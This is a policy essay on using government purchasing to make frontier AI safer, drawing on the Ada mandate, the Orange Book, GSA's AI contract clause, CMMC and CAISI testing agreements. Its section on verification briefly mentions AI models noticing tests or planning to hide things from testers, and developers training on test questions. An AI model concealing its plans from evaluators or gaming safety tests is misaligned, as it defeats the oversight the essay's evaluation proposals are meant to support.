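The reviewers recommended keeping the rule for warfighting software and spending about $15 million a year on Ada's tools. The Pentagon instead dropped the rule altogether in 1997. In a defence trade magazine, Keller quoted an executive at a leading Ada supplier who thought the change might help the language, because many engineers resented having to use it.

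A government that required a particular training method for frontier models would repeat the less successful part of this experiment. Commercial demand drives AI development, and developers change their methods quickly. Requiring a method is more promising for something only the government needs, such as a secure facility for classified work.

### The turn to performance requirements

While the Ada rule was still in force, the Pentagon turned against detailed specifications. Defence Secretary William Perry complained that chips sold commercially for a few dollars cost $10 or $20 in their military version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*. In June 1994, Perry ordered buyers to describe the performance they needed, or to use a civilian standard if that was impractical (Department of Defense, *Specifications & Standards*, 1994). They could use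 a military specification only as a last resort and with a waiver. Because Ada was itself a military standard, some officials were unsure whether the Ada rule still applied, and the Pentagon had to issue a memo, later posted online by Bassman, confirming that it did.

Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that the reform covered more than 30,000 specifications and that officials expected it to save almost $1 billion a year. There was reason for caution about that forecast. *Acquisition Reform* (1994), by Congress's auditor, GAO, noted that the Pentagon had been attempting similar reforms for more than 20 years with only modest success.

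The reform widened choice by letting contractors propose commercial parts and their own designs. Its effect on quality is harder to establish, but in 2008 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported a sharp rise in systems that failed their final tests because of poor reliability and similar faults. The task force blamed several causes, including the loss of specifications and standards and deep cuts in acquisition and testing staff.

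In his order, Perry also told the armed services to reduce government testing and inspection. But a buyer that stops prescribing the design depends more on testing the finished product. A government that replaced a list of AI safety measures with a performance requirement would need to spend some of the money it saved on testers.

### Tests that expire

AI tests can go out of date before a supplier delivers. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

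Suppose a government had decided in March to require its strictest security for any model that scored above 50%, expecting this to affect a rare model several years away. The rule would have applied within eight months. If the threshold had been 90%, whether the rule applied would have depended on the test setup, so a contract has to specify the setup as well as the threshold.

A safety test can also stop being useful if developers train on its questions or attackers find methods it doesn't cover. The government could allow for this in several ways without negotiating a new contract each time.

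| Way of updating | What the contract fixes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same difficulty | The skill and the pass mark | No help once every model has mastered the skill |
| Latest version of an outside standard | Who writes the standard, and the notice period | The supplier can't predict the cost, and firms will lobby the authors |
| Comparison with rival models | The required rank or margin | Every model on sale may be unsafe |
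| Fixed attack budget | The testers' hours and money | The test gets harder as the testers' tools improve |
| Panel that can tighten the test | The most that changes may cost the supplier each year | The panel must estimate the supplier's costs |

For resistance to misuse, it is probably best to fix the attack budget, for example at 500 hours of testing. Testers can use whatever methods are current, so 500 hours in 2028 should be a tougher test than 500 hours today. That suits the government, since real attackers will have better tools too, but the developer should expect the test to get harder and account for that in its price.

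A panel could handle changes that a fixed budget doesn't capture, such as adding a new weapon to the list. If compliance costs $200 million, the contract might let the panel add requirements costing up to $20 million a year. If they cost more, the government would pay the difference or let the developer leave with its costs covered. Without a limit, the developer would face hold-up again.

Agencies might also update their terms in different ways. The Pentagon faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when contractors were following different specifications for similar work in the same plant. *DoD Announces Single Process Initiative Policy* (DVIDS, 1996) describes the solution, which was to change all the existing contracts at a facility together. Governments buying from the same AI developer could also agree to change their contracts together.

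The physical requirements for protecting model weights need slower updates, because nobody can redesign a chip or rebuild a data centre every year. A contract could fix these requirements when the developer orders the chips and starts construction, and allow annual changes to software and staffing rules.

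## What governments now require in AI contracts

The US government has been writing rules for its AI contracts since 2024, mainly to protect its own data and avoid depending on one supplier. Some terms also cover how a model behaves and who may test it, and their history suggests what suppliers will accept from a large buyer.

### Federal purchasing guidance

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies. In March 2024, under President Biden, it issued M-24-10, a memo on managing AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Whether a system fell into that category depended on its use, so software that controlled a dam would qualify but might not if a press office used it. The memo encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask for the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. That autumn OMB issued M-24-18, a memo on buying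 AI.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revise the purchasing memo to match his policy of American dominance in AI, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB issued the replacement, M-25-22, in April. In that memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at reasonable cost. Agencies must prefer American products and avoid getting locked in to one vendor. Their contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

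The limit on training data restricts how the developer builds its model. But the developer complies by leaving data out, which does not make the model that everyone else uses any safer.

### The "unbiased" model

In July 2025 the government began to specify how a model should behave. Trump's order on "woke AI" allows agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Under ideological neutrality, the model must be nonpartisan, and its developer must not intentionally build political judgements into its answers.

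That December, OMB turned the order into purchasing guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Vendors mostly have to provide paperwork: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and limitations, and guidance for users. They must also give users a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own bias tests.

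Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency that relies only on the vendor's documents is accepting self-attestation, the vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement.

An agency could run its own check on part of the neutrality principle. For example, it could write 400 pairs of requests, such as one for the best arguments for a higher minimum wage and one for the best arguments against. If the model refused 6% of the requests on one side and 1% on the other, the agency would have evidence of uneven treatment it could show a court.

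But a model could pass this test by refusing to discuss politics. The result would also depend on who chose the pairs, and a new administration might choose different ones. The two principles conflict for some pairs. If one request is for evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other is for evidence that they don't, a model that treats both equally is not being truthful. The ban on *intentional* bias is even harder to check, because the same slanted answer could come from a developer's instructions or, by accident, from the training data. The government would need the developer's internal records to tell which.

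Factual accuracy is easier to test because the agency can use questions with known answers. The agency would still need a pass mark, and the principles don't contain one.

### Three texts of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through. In March 2026 it published a draft standard clause for AI, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required contractors to keep government data separate from other customers' data, log every time a person looked at it, and delete it when the contract ended. It would also have required them to use only American AI systems.

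The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under that licence, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The supplier would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights.

This exception would have treated safeguards trained into a model differently from separate filters. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, or put a filter in front of it. The draft would apparently have let the developer leave the training alone but required it to remove the filter for a lawful government request. A biodefence laboratory might have a good reason to make such a request, but the draft did not require the laboratory to show first that it could handle the answers safely. The government would therefore have been using its buying power to weaken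 safeguards against misuse. The Pentagon was making a similar demand for "all lawful uses" in its own contracts.

GSA dropped the licence after industry objected. Its June revision limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models, and it did not require contractors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

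The trade association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence, but many suppliers were still unhappy. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June text. Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government through channels other than GSA (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

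GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which changes its contracting rules before the formal rulemaking is complete. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October.

GSA greatly weakened the requirement for unbiased models between the March draft and the final version. The March draft required "commercial efforts" to follow both principles and made a contractor liable for the cost of removing its system if the government terminated the contract for a violation. In June, GSA dropped a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma and let contractors correct a violation before facing termination. The final version omits the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgements. It requires the contractor to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first when it answers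 factual questions, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who thinks the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also quoted there, worries about what remains. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and McSherry does not know exactly what that means. Contractors must also still hand over, on request, documents about the principles that GSA deleted.

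A government that wanted safer models could have the same problem. If it required a model to be "safe" without a test that both sides accepted, suppliers would have good reason to negotiate the requirement down to reasonable efforts. A court could then judge only whether the developer had tried to make the model safe. A purchase commitment can't work on those terms, because the government is paying for a result.

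### What the final clause protects

The final clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product such as a chatbot or AI agent in which an LLM is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It does not apply if the contractor uses AI only internally, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA planned to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

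The main terms fall under the four kinds of condition as follows.

| Term | Kind of condition | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Secure deletion of government data when the contract ends | Building and security | Government data |
| Reasonable efforts to give accurate, objective answers | Behaviour | Officials who rely on the answers |
| Notice of a material violation within 72 hours | Testing and reporting | Mostly government data |
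| Notice of weaker guardrails within seven days | Testing and reporting | Safety of the model, among other things |
| Summaries of an agent's recorded actions | Access | The government's ability to trace errors |
| Time to try a replacement model | Access | Continuity of service |
| Government's own automated tests | Access | Safety of the model, among other things |

The March draft's security terms required safeguards against theft only for government data, not for the developer's underlying frontier model, and GSA's later revisions tied the clause more closely to that data. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the contractor must also delete "fine-tuned model weights" when a contract ends. These are weights that the contractor adjusted for the government, and they may contain traces of the government's data.

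The requirement to report weaker guardrails bears more directly on model safety. For example, if a developer updates its model to refuse fewer harmless chemistry questions and then finds that the model also gives more dangerous answers, the contractor must notify the government within seven days of identifying the problem. It must explain the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and what harm it found.

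But the contractor does not have to reverse the update. The seven days start only when somebody identifies the problem, so a company that runs few tests will have little to report. And because the term covers only changes, a model complies even if its guardrails were weak from the start. GSA could fix much of this by requiring the contractor to run a specified test before every update and submit the results before the new version reaches government users.

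The government's right to run its own tests may be the most useful safety term. GSA can use automated benchmarks to assess a model's safety in the system as officials use it, and can suspend the model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. The March draft also counted the tests as government data that GSA could keep secret, which would have made it harder for developers to train on the test questions.

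GSA could automate tests of whether an agent stays within its permissions and admits failure. Automated tests cannot reproduce 500 hours of attacks by human experts or measure how well a developer protects its model weights. The clause also covers only the system configured for government users, so if that system failed a test, the developer could fix it without changing the public version.

There is also no pass mark, so the agency would have to decide what to do about a bad result after its staff had come to depend on the model, and an official with a deadline might well keep using it.

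### Time to try a replacement

Before a contractor withdraws or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model still works. The minimum overlap is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An agency could use that time to run the same safety tests on both models.

This notice requirement probably adds little to what large developers already do. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told its customers that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November and recommended a newer one. Zava notes that this was 61 days' notice, about twice what the clause requires for a major version.

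A longer period would also burden the government. If a developer replaced its model every seven weeks, the current pace of frontier releases, and an agency used the full 30 days every time, the agency would spend about 60% of the year evaluating replacements. It would probably skip some tests unless it had automated most of them.

Many agencies buy AI through a contractor that builds a developer's model into its own product. If the developer retires the model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Buying through a contractor therefore gives the agency less control over when the model changes.

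Zava recommends that private companies copy the clause's structure when they renew their AI contracts. If many did, the terms would cover more of a developer's customers than government contracts alone. So far this is one commentator's advice, and Zava doubts that a private buyer would have GSA's bargaining power.

### Which suppliers the terms reach

A requirement changes how a frontier model is built only if it applies to the developer. GSA often contracts instead with a company further down the supply chain, so the clause relies on "flow-down", which requires the contractor to put the same terms into its agreements with subcontractors.

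The June draft would have extended the requirements to everyone in the supply chain, including developers with no government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open-weight model might never see government data and could not meet the obligations. Palantir argued that it was irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it did not control.

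GSA's final clause largely adopted Nvidia's position that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The terms flow down to firms that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, but only if they handle government data.

This is sensible for protecting data but not for making models safer. If a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never sees the government's data and has no obligations under the clause. But only the developer could have trained the model differently or protected its weights during training. The contractor can add a filter or choose another model. A safety clause would need to apply to the developer, and GSA would face the same objections that suppliers raised to the June draft.

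GSA accepts rather weak proof of compliance for the developers it does reach. A contractor shows compliance through its subcontracts, its subcontractors' attestations and a record of its own checks on them. It must make its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. But a small reseller can hardly inspect a frontier laboratory, so it may have no way of knowing if a developer signs a false statement. The 72-hour deadline for reporting violations helps only if somebody in the supply chain notices a violation and admits it.

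Liability is also limited. If GSA terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's share of the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25% of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. A frontier developer would worry more about losing future sales than about this cost.

### Security requirements for defence contracts

Congress has come closer to requiring protection for model weights. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, then add the framework to its contract rules. The framework must cover risks including insiders, poisoned training data, tampering and theft, and the section's definition of AI technology includes model weights. Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026.

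This condition covers how the developer builds and secures its model. Unlike GSA's data terms, it could protect people who never use the government's version, because a stolen frontier model is dangerous no matter who the original customer was.

How much the measure achieves will depend on the rules the Pentagon writes. Congress suggested extending existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires defence contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information on their networks. Some contractors assess themselves, while those with more sensitive work need an outside or government assessor. Which kind of assessment the Pentagon requires matters for frontier models, because letting developers assess their own defences would produce another self-attestation.

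The framework would also have to specify where model weights must be protected. A developer could keep the Pentagon's copy in a secure facility while leaving the same weights on its ordinary research computers, where a thief could steal them more easily. To prevent this, the rules would need to cover every copy from the start of training, which would affect the developer's whole business.

Section 1513 gives developers some warning of what the Pentagon will want, which helps because secure buildings take years to prepare. But it doesn't commit the Pentagon to buy anything from a developer that invests early, and that developer would have to guess both the standard and the size of the reward.

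### European model clauses

European public bodies can use model contract clauses for buying AI, written by a network of procurement specialists with the European Commission's support. The clauses are voluntary. The network based them on terms the city of Amsterdam had developed for buying algorithms, and published an updated version in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. One version covers AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. A lighter version covers other systems.

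The high-risk version covers all four kinds of condition. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data and keep technical documentation. The supplier must also make the system accurate, robust and secure, and allow human oversight. The buyer can have the supplier's compliance audited and ask for an explanation of how the system reached a decision about a particular person.

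These terms cover more of how a supplier works than GSA's clause does, but much of their effect depends on details that the parties set in annexes to each contract, such as the level of accuracy and the security measures. A city buying software to sort benefit applications might require it to flag at least 95% of incomplete forms. The city would struggle to set a figure for resistance to biological misuse, and has little reason to try, since the software's worst likely failure is a wrong decision about someone's benefits.

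The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. A European buyer that copied those duties into a contract would be paying for what the law already requires. To get more than that, the buyer would have to require stricter protection or obtain access that the Act doesn't give it.

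### Best efforts for features that don't exist yet

These American and European terms are conditions on ordinary purchases. None of them commits a government to buy a set volume, to pay more for a safer model, or to pay a supplier for a safety property it has not yet achieved.

GSA's clause deals with missing features in one place, its requirements for AI agents. The contractor must provide a summary of the actions the system recorded, the sources it retrieved and the people who reviewed its data, which GSA cautions is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". According to Zava, if the system lacks a required capability when GSA awards the contract, the contractor may provide something else while it makes its best efforts to develop the capability.

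GSA is therefore willing to buy a product before all of it is ready, which is nearly the opposite of a purchase commitment. Under GSA's terms, a developer that has already built good records of its agents' actions cannot charge extra for them, and a developer that is still trying to build them can win the same order.

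## How a buyer could verify safety, and the access this needs

A government that pays extra for a safer model has to find out whether it received one. It can accept the developer's own statement (self-attestation), rely on an outside assessor, or run its own tests. The developer knows its model best but loses money if it reports a failure. An outside assessor may depend on the developer for fees and repeat business. Government testers don't have that conflict, but they see only what the developer shows them.

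### What the testers may see

Whoever does the testing, the contract has to say what they may examine, because each kind of access answers different questions.

| Access | What testers can check | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests, stays within its permissions and reports planted failures | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
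| A version with safeguards removed | What a thief or a successful attacker could do with the model | How well the safeguards work |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it noticed the test or planned to hide something | Any thinking it doesn't write down |
| Training records | Whether the developer trained the model on the test questions | Anything the developer didn't record |
| Staff and premises | Whether people follow the security rules, and whether the records are complete | How the model itself behaves |

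Suppose a model refuses 200 requests for help with a cyberattack. Testers who see only its outputs can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or is declining to use it. If a version without safeguards completes 150 of the requests, only the safeguards prevent attackers from using the model's skill, and the government would want its testers to try much harder to break those safeguards.

Deeper access is also riskier to give. A model without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and training records contain a developer's most valuable trade secrets. A government that asked for either would need its own secure rooms and vetted staff.

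### The Orange Book

The closest precedent is a US programme that rated the security of commercial computer systems in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers called its rulebook, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the programme to the US Air Force, which by 1970 wanted to let people without security clearance use computers that held classified files. The country's leading experts had just advised that no existing system could keep those users out of the files.

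At first the Pentagon paid research contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria, evaluate products companies were already selling, and list the ones that passed. In 1981 the National Security Agency (NSA) opened an evaluation centre that charged vendors nothing. The centre published the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983, and they became a Pentagon standard at the end of 1985.

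The book sorted products into seven classes. Each class included the requirements of the one below it.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of each user's security-related actions | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users can't override | 28 |
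| B2 | Labels on everything, and a formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A small, separate core that enforces security | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design fits the policy | 4 |

Four-fifths of the evaluations were at C2 or B1, according to Lipner's counts, which include repeat evaluations of new versions. The programme's designers had regarded B1 as "training wheels" and expected vendors to move on to the higher classes, where they thought the real security was.

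*If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* by Marvin Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist, explains the reason for a single scale. Some experts had wanted vendors to choose requirements to suit each use. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, replied that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare security designs, so they needed a short ordered list. A government buying AI would face the same choice between a scale its officials can use and one that fits the product.

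Even the top class, A1, left a gap because it required a proof about the design but no proof that the finished program matched it. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) quotes two specialists in automated proof who called this a "travesty", because one team could write the code while another wrote the specification. Other researchers defended the practice because a proof about the design could expose serious flaws early, and a proof of the whole system would be out of date by the time anyone finished it. A safety case for a frontier model could have the same gap if it described the developer's plans rather than the delivered model.

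### Years of evaluation

Vendors had helped write the criteria and thought they knew how to pass. They were first surprised in 1984, when the evaluators gave IBM's security product RACF a C1, although an early draft of the criteria had named it as an example of C2. The participants disagree on why. Lipner recalls that RACF let new files contain remnants of deleted ones, while Schaefer recalls that IBM let customers switch off the record of users' actions.

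The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary that the evaluators and vendors lacked. The writers often gave different answers when officials asked them what a phrase meant. The centre began to publish formal interpretations, which took from weeks to years and, by Schaefer's account, always seemed to add requirements. Staff called this "criteria creep". A 1988 entry on a discussion board that the centre ran for both sides defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

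The evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the book required little design documentation at those levels. Vendors hired people to write them. According to Lipner, the documents served to satisfy the evaluators and did not guide the engineers who built the product.

Many evaluators were recent graduates who had never built a large system, which slowed the work further. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* reports that the centre was completing about five evaluations a year by 1990, while vendors took three to six years to develop and release a product. Ratings often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, got its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. The centre later created a shortcut for updated versions of products it had already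 rated, but while Schaefer was there, the staff could not agree on how to apply it at B2 or above.

Some buyers adopted products before they had been evaluated. The database company Sybase spent five years building a product to B1 requirements and released it in February 1990, before the centre had finished writing its criteria for databases. The Air Force adopted it and expected to use it for a full year before seeing any evaluation.

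A rating also applied only to the configuration the evaluators had examined. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT held only for a computer that was not connected to others and had its floppy drives disabled. Few customers used it that way. An AI model can have the same problem if testers examine it alone and an agency then connects it to email, files and the internet.

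If five AI developers each released a frontier model every seven weeks, a government would have to evaluate about 37 models a year, more than seven times as many as the centre did in 1990. It would have seven weeks to evaluate each model before the developer released the next one.

### "C2 by '92"

With so few products on its list, the government tried to create demand. A 1987 directive, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protections by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information.

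The number of evaluations rose, though after the slogan's deadline. The centre completed six in 1992, five in 1993 and 17 in 1994. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so an agency could hardly buy a commercial system that hadn't gone through C2 evaluation. Lipner credits the programme with raising vendors' awareness of security, and C2's features are now common, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

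Individual agencies could still get around the rules. The National Academies' committee examined 30 federal invitations to bid from 1989. Five had no security requirements, and only 13 referred to the official security standards. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no conforming product existed. A participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that invitations would imply strong security requirements, "and then they would be waived, watered down". At one point the Pentagon had no rule requiring it to buy only evaluated security products, according to AFCEA's *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation*, although a stricter policy was coming.

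Competition law could also block a strict requirement. After Honeywell's Multics became the first B2 system, the Air Force wanted to require B2 in a tender. A procurement officer refused because no other company could qualify in time, which would make the requirement anticompetitive. The same problem could arise if one AI developer meets a demanding safety standard before the others. An advance commitment reduces this problem by giving rivals time to meet the standard before the government buys.

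Other officials asked for too much. At least one tender required class A2, which had been cut from the final book because nobody could meet it. The evaluation centre's own director and most of its office heads found the commercial products on its list awkward and declined to use any of them.

### Why Digital cancelled its secure kernel

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, sought an A1 rating for its VAX security kernel, a small layer of software that would control everything else running on the company's VAX computers. Digital conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype working by 1984 and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. The trials went well, and the engineers believed the kernel could earn the rating, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

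Lipner himself was the manager who cancelled the product. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there were too few customers, and that cancelling was better business than selling "an unprofitable offering". The hardware the kernel ran on had become slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines. To save time, the engineers had left out support for Ethernet, which potential users wanted. The product was also built for many people sharing one computer, but customers had largely moved to individual workstations. Digital could have fixed all of this, but did not expect to earn the money back.

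Government policy shrank the market further. While the rest of the government was asking industry to build B3 and A1 systems, the State Department controlled their export so tightly that Digital expected to lose even sales to close NATO allies.

Other companies had similar results. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 units of the original SCOMP, the first A1 system. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5% to the market for a B3 product, so Honeywell dropped the formal proofs. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a security consultancy.

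The government had encouraged companies to expect a market but had not promised to buy anything. A purchase commitment for several hundred A1 systems would have given Digital a sales figure to weigh against its costs. The commitment would not have made the evaluation faster or the hardware newer, and the government might have ended up with several hundred outdated computers.

The ratings were also a weaker guide to security than their designers had hoped. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. By then an international scheme had replaced the Orange Book, and its members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit. In 2014 the scheme's American arm stopped broad evaluations of operating systems and kept only narrow tests of specific features. *The Economic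 and Public Policy Context*, a chapter of the report *Trust in Cyberspace*, identifies an underlying difficulty: engineers can define and measure reliability, but there seems to be no testable definition of security.

Lipner concludes that the programme did more harm than good. He is not a neutral observer, because he reviewed the criteria before publication and later had to satisfy them as a vendor. But Schaefer, who ran the other side of the process, also blames its slowness for driving vendors away.

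### Defence contractors that graded themselves

The Pentagon later took the opposite approach with its contractors' networks. By the end of 2017, a standard contract clause required firms that held certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, but the firms vouched for their own compliance and in most cases nobody checked.

When the Pentagon's inspector general did check, five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 found that contractors met the requirements inconsistently. Some failures were basic, such as weak passwords and accounts without a second login step. These firms had a contractual duty to comply and the prospect of further defence work, and the measures they skipped were cheap compared with protecting a frontier model's weights.

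The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to add outside checks. It redesigned the scheme in 2021 and began to include it in contracts on 10 November 2025. Firms covered by the 110 requirements either assess themselves or hire an accredited private assessor every three years, depending on the contract. Under the published timetable, private assessment becomes a regular contract condition from 10 November 2026, and the full scheme applies two years later.

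CMMC allows a conditional pass. A firm that scores at least 80% and has no critical gaps can win the contract, then has 180 days to fix the rest. A purchase commitment for AI could use a similar rule for security measures, so that a developer wouldn't lose a billion-dollar sale over one unfinished measure. A conditional pass would make less sense for a model that gave testers instructions for making a weapon.

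The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took six years to get from its announcement to the first contracts, even though the security requirements already existed. CMMC certification does not cover how an AI model behaves. A government that wanted outside assessors for frontier AI would have to agree on the requirements as well as train the assessors.

### What AI suppliers disclose about themselves

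Self-reporting is also common in public purchases of AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local, asks suppliers to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how their system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from government.

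Two researchers scored each FactSheet from one to three using a published scale. Suppliers did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. But 22 got the lowest score for describing their training data. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods".

Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a performance measure but left out the number. Suppliers that did give a figure often reported something like 90% accuracy in internal testing without describing the test, and none used a publicly available set of test questions. A city could not have used these FactSheets to compare the performance of two products.

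The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable register, so suppliers treated them partly as advertising. Suppliers also worried about legal risk and about what competitors might learn. Officials often lacked the expertise to interpret technical answers, and one said she wasn't interested in how the system worked as long as it solved the problem.

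These were mainly small companies selling chatbots and permit software to local government. Frontier developers publish far more about their models, but the suppliers' reasons for saying little would also apply to them, and with a large payment at stake they would have more to lose from an unflattering answer. A government could reduce the fear of competitors by keeping the answers confidential, but it would still need somebody able to check them.

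### The access that governments have now

US government testers already get access to some frontier models before the public does. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute would study the models' abilities and risks and suggest safety improvements. CAISI now has agreements with five developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations.

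CAISI also has an agreement with GSA, whose standard AI clause gives the government a right to run its own tests. The agreement matters because it connects CAISI's testing expertise to GSA's contracts. The Orange Book's evaluators had no comparable control over purchasing, and agencies bought what they liked.

The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 adds a second route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies are to build a classified test of how good models are at hacking. If a model scores above a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to a first group of "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

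This test sorts models by ability. It doesn't establish whether a model is safe, and developers don't pass or fail it. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at biology could stay below the threshold.

The federation's main complaint is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet the threshold, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They also have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The federation accepts that another layer of review would take time, and the order's 30-day limit leaves little. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted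 partner, since none exist.

A purchase commitment couldn't depend on a completely secret test, because developers wouldn't know what to aim for. A government could publish the skill being tested, the scoring method and the pass mark, and keep only the questions secret.

### What a purchase contract would add

Even if developers already give CAISI access, one reason for a government to pay for it is that a developer under contract would lose the sale if it withdrew the access. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to obtain federal money can also owe three times the government's loss. This makes even self-attestation more credible under contract, provided someone eventually discovers the lie.

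A contract could also set how long the access lasts. A three-year commitment might cover every frontier model a developer trained in that time, about 22 at the current pace, and remain in force even if the chief executive changed or the parties disagreed over a bad result. The contract could also cover models that the developer uses only internally, which the 2024 announcement doesn't mention. It could specify which version the testers get, how many hours they have, and whether they may tell the purchasing agency what they find.

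However, tying money to the results could make access worse. Under the current agreements, a developer that shows CAISI a weakness gets free advice. If the same weakness could cost it a billion-dollar contract, its lawyers might decide what the testers see. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a supplier had answered openly because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the questions weren't a trap. Orange Book evaluations, by contrast, became adversarial because the evaluators' opinion decided whether the vendor had a product to sell.

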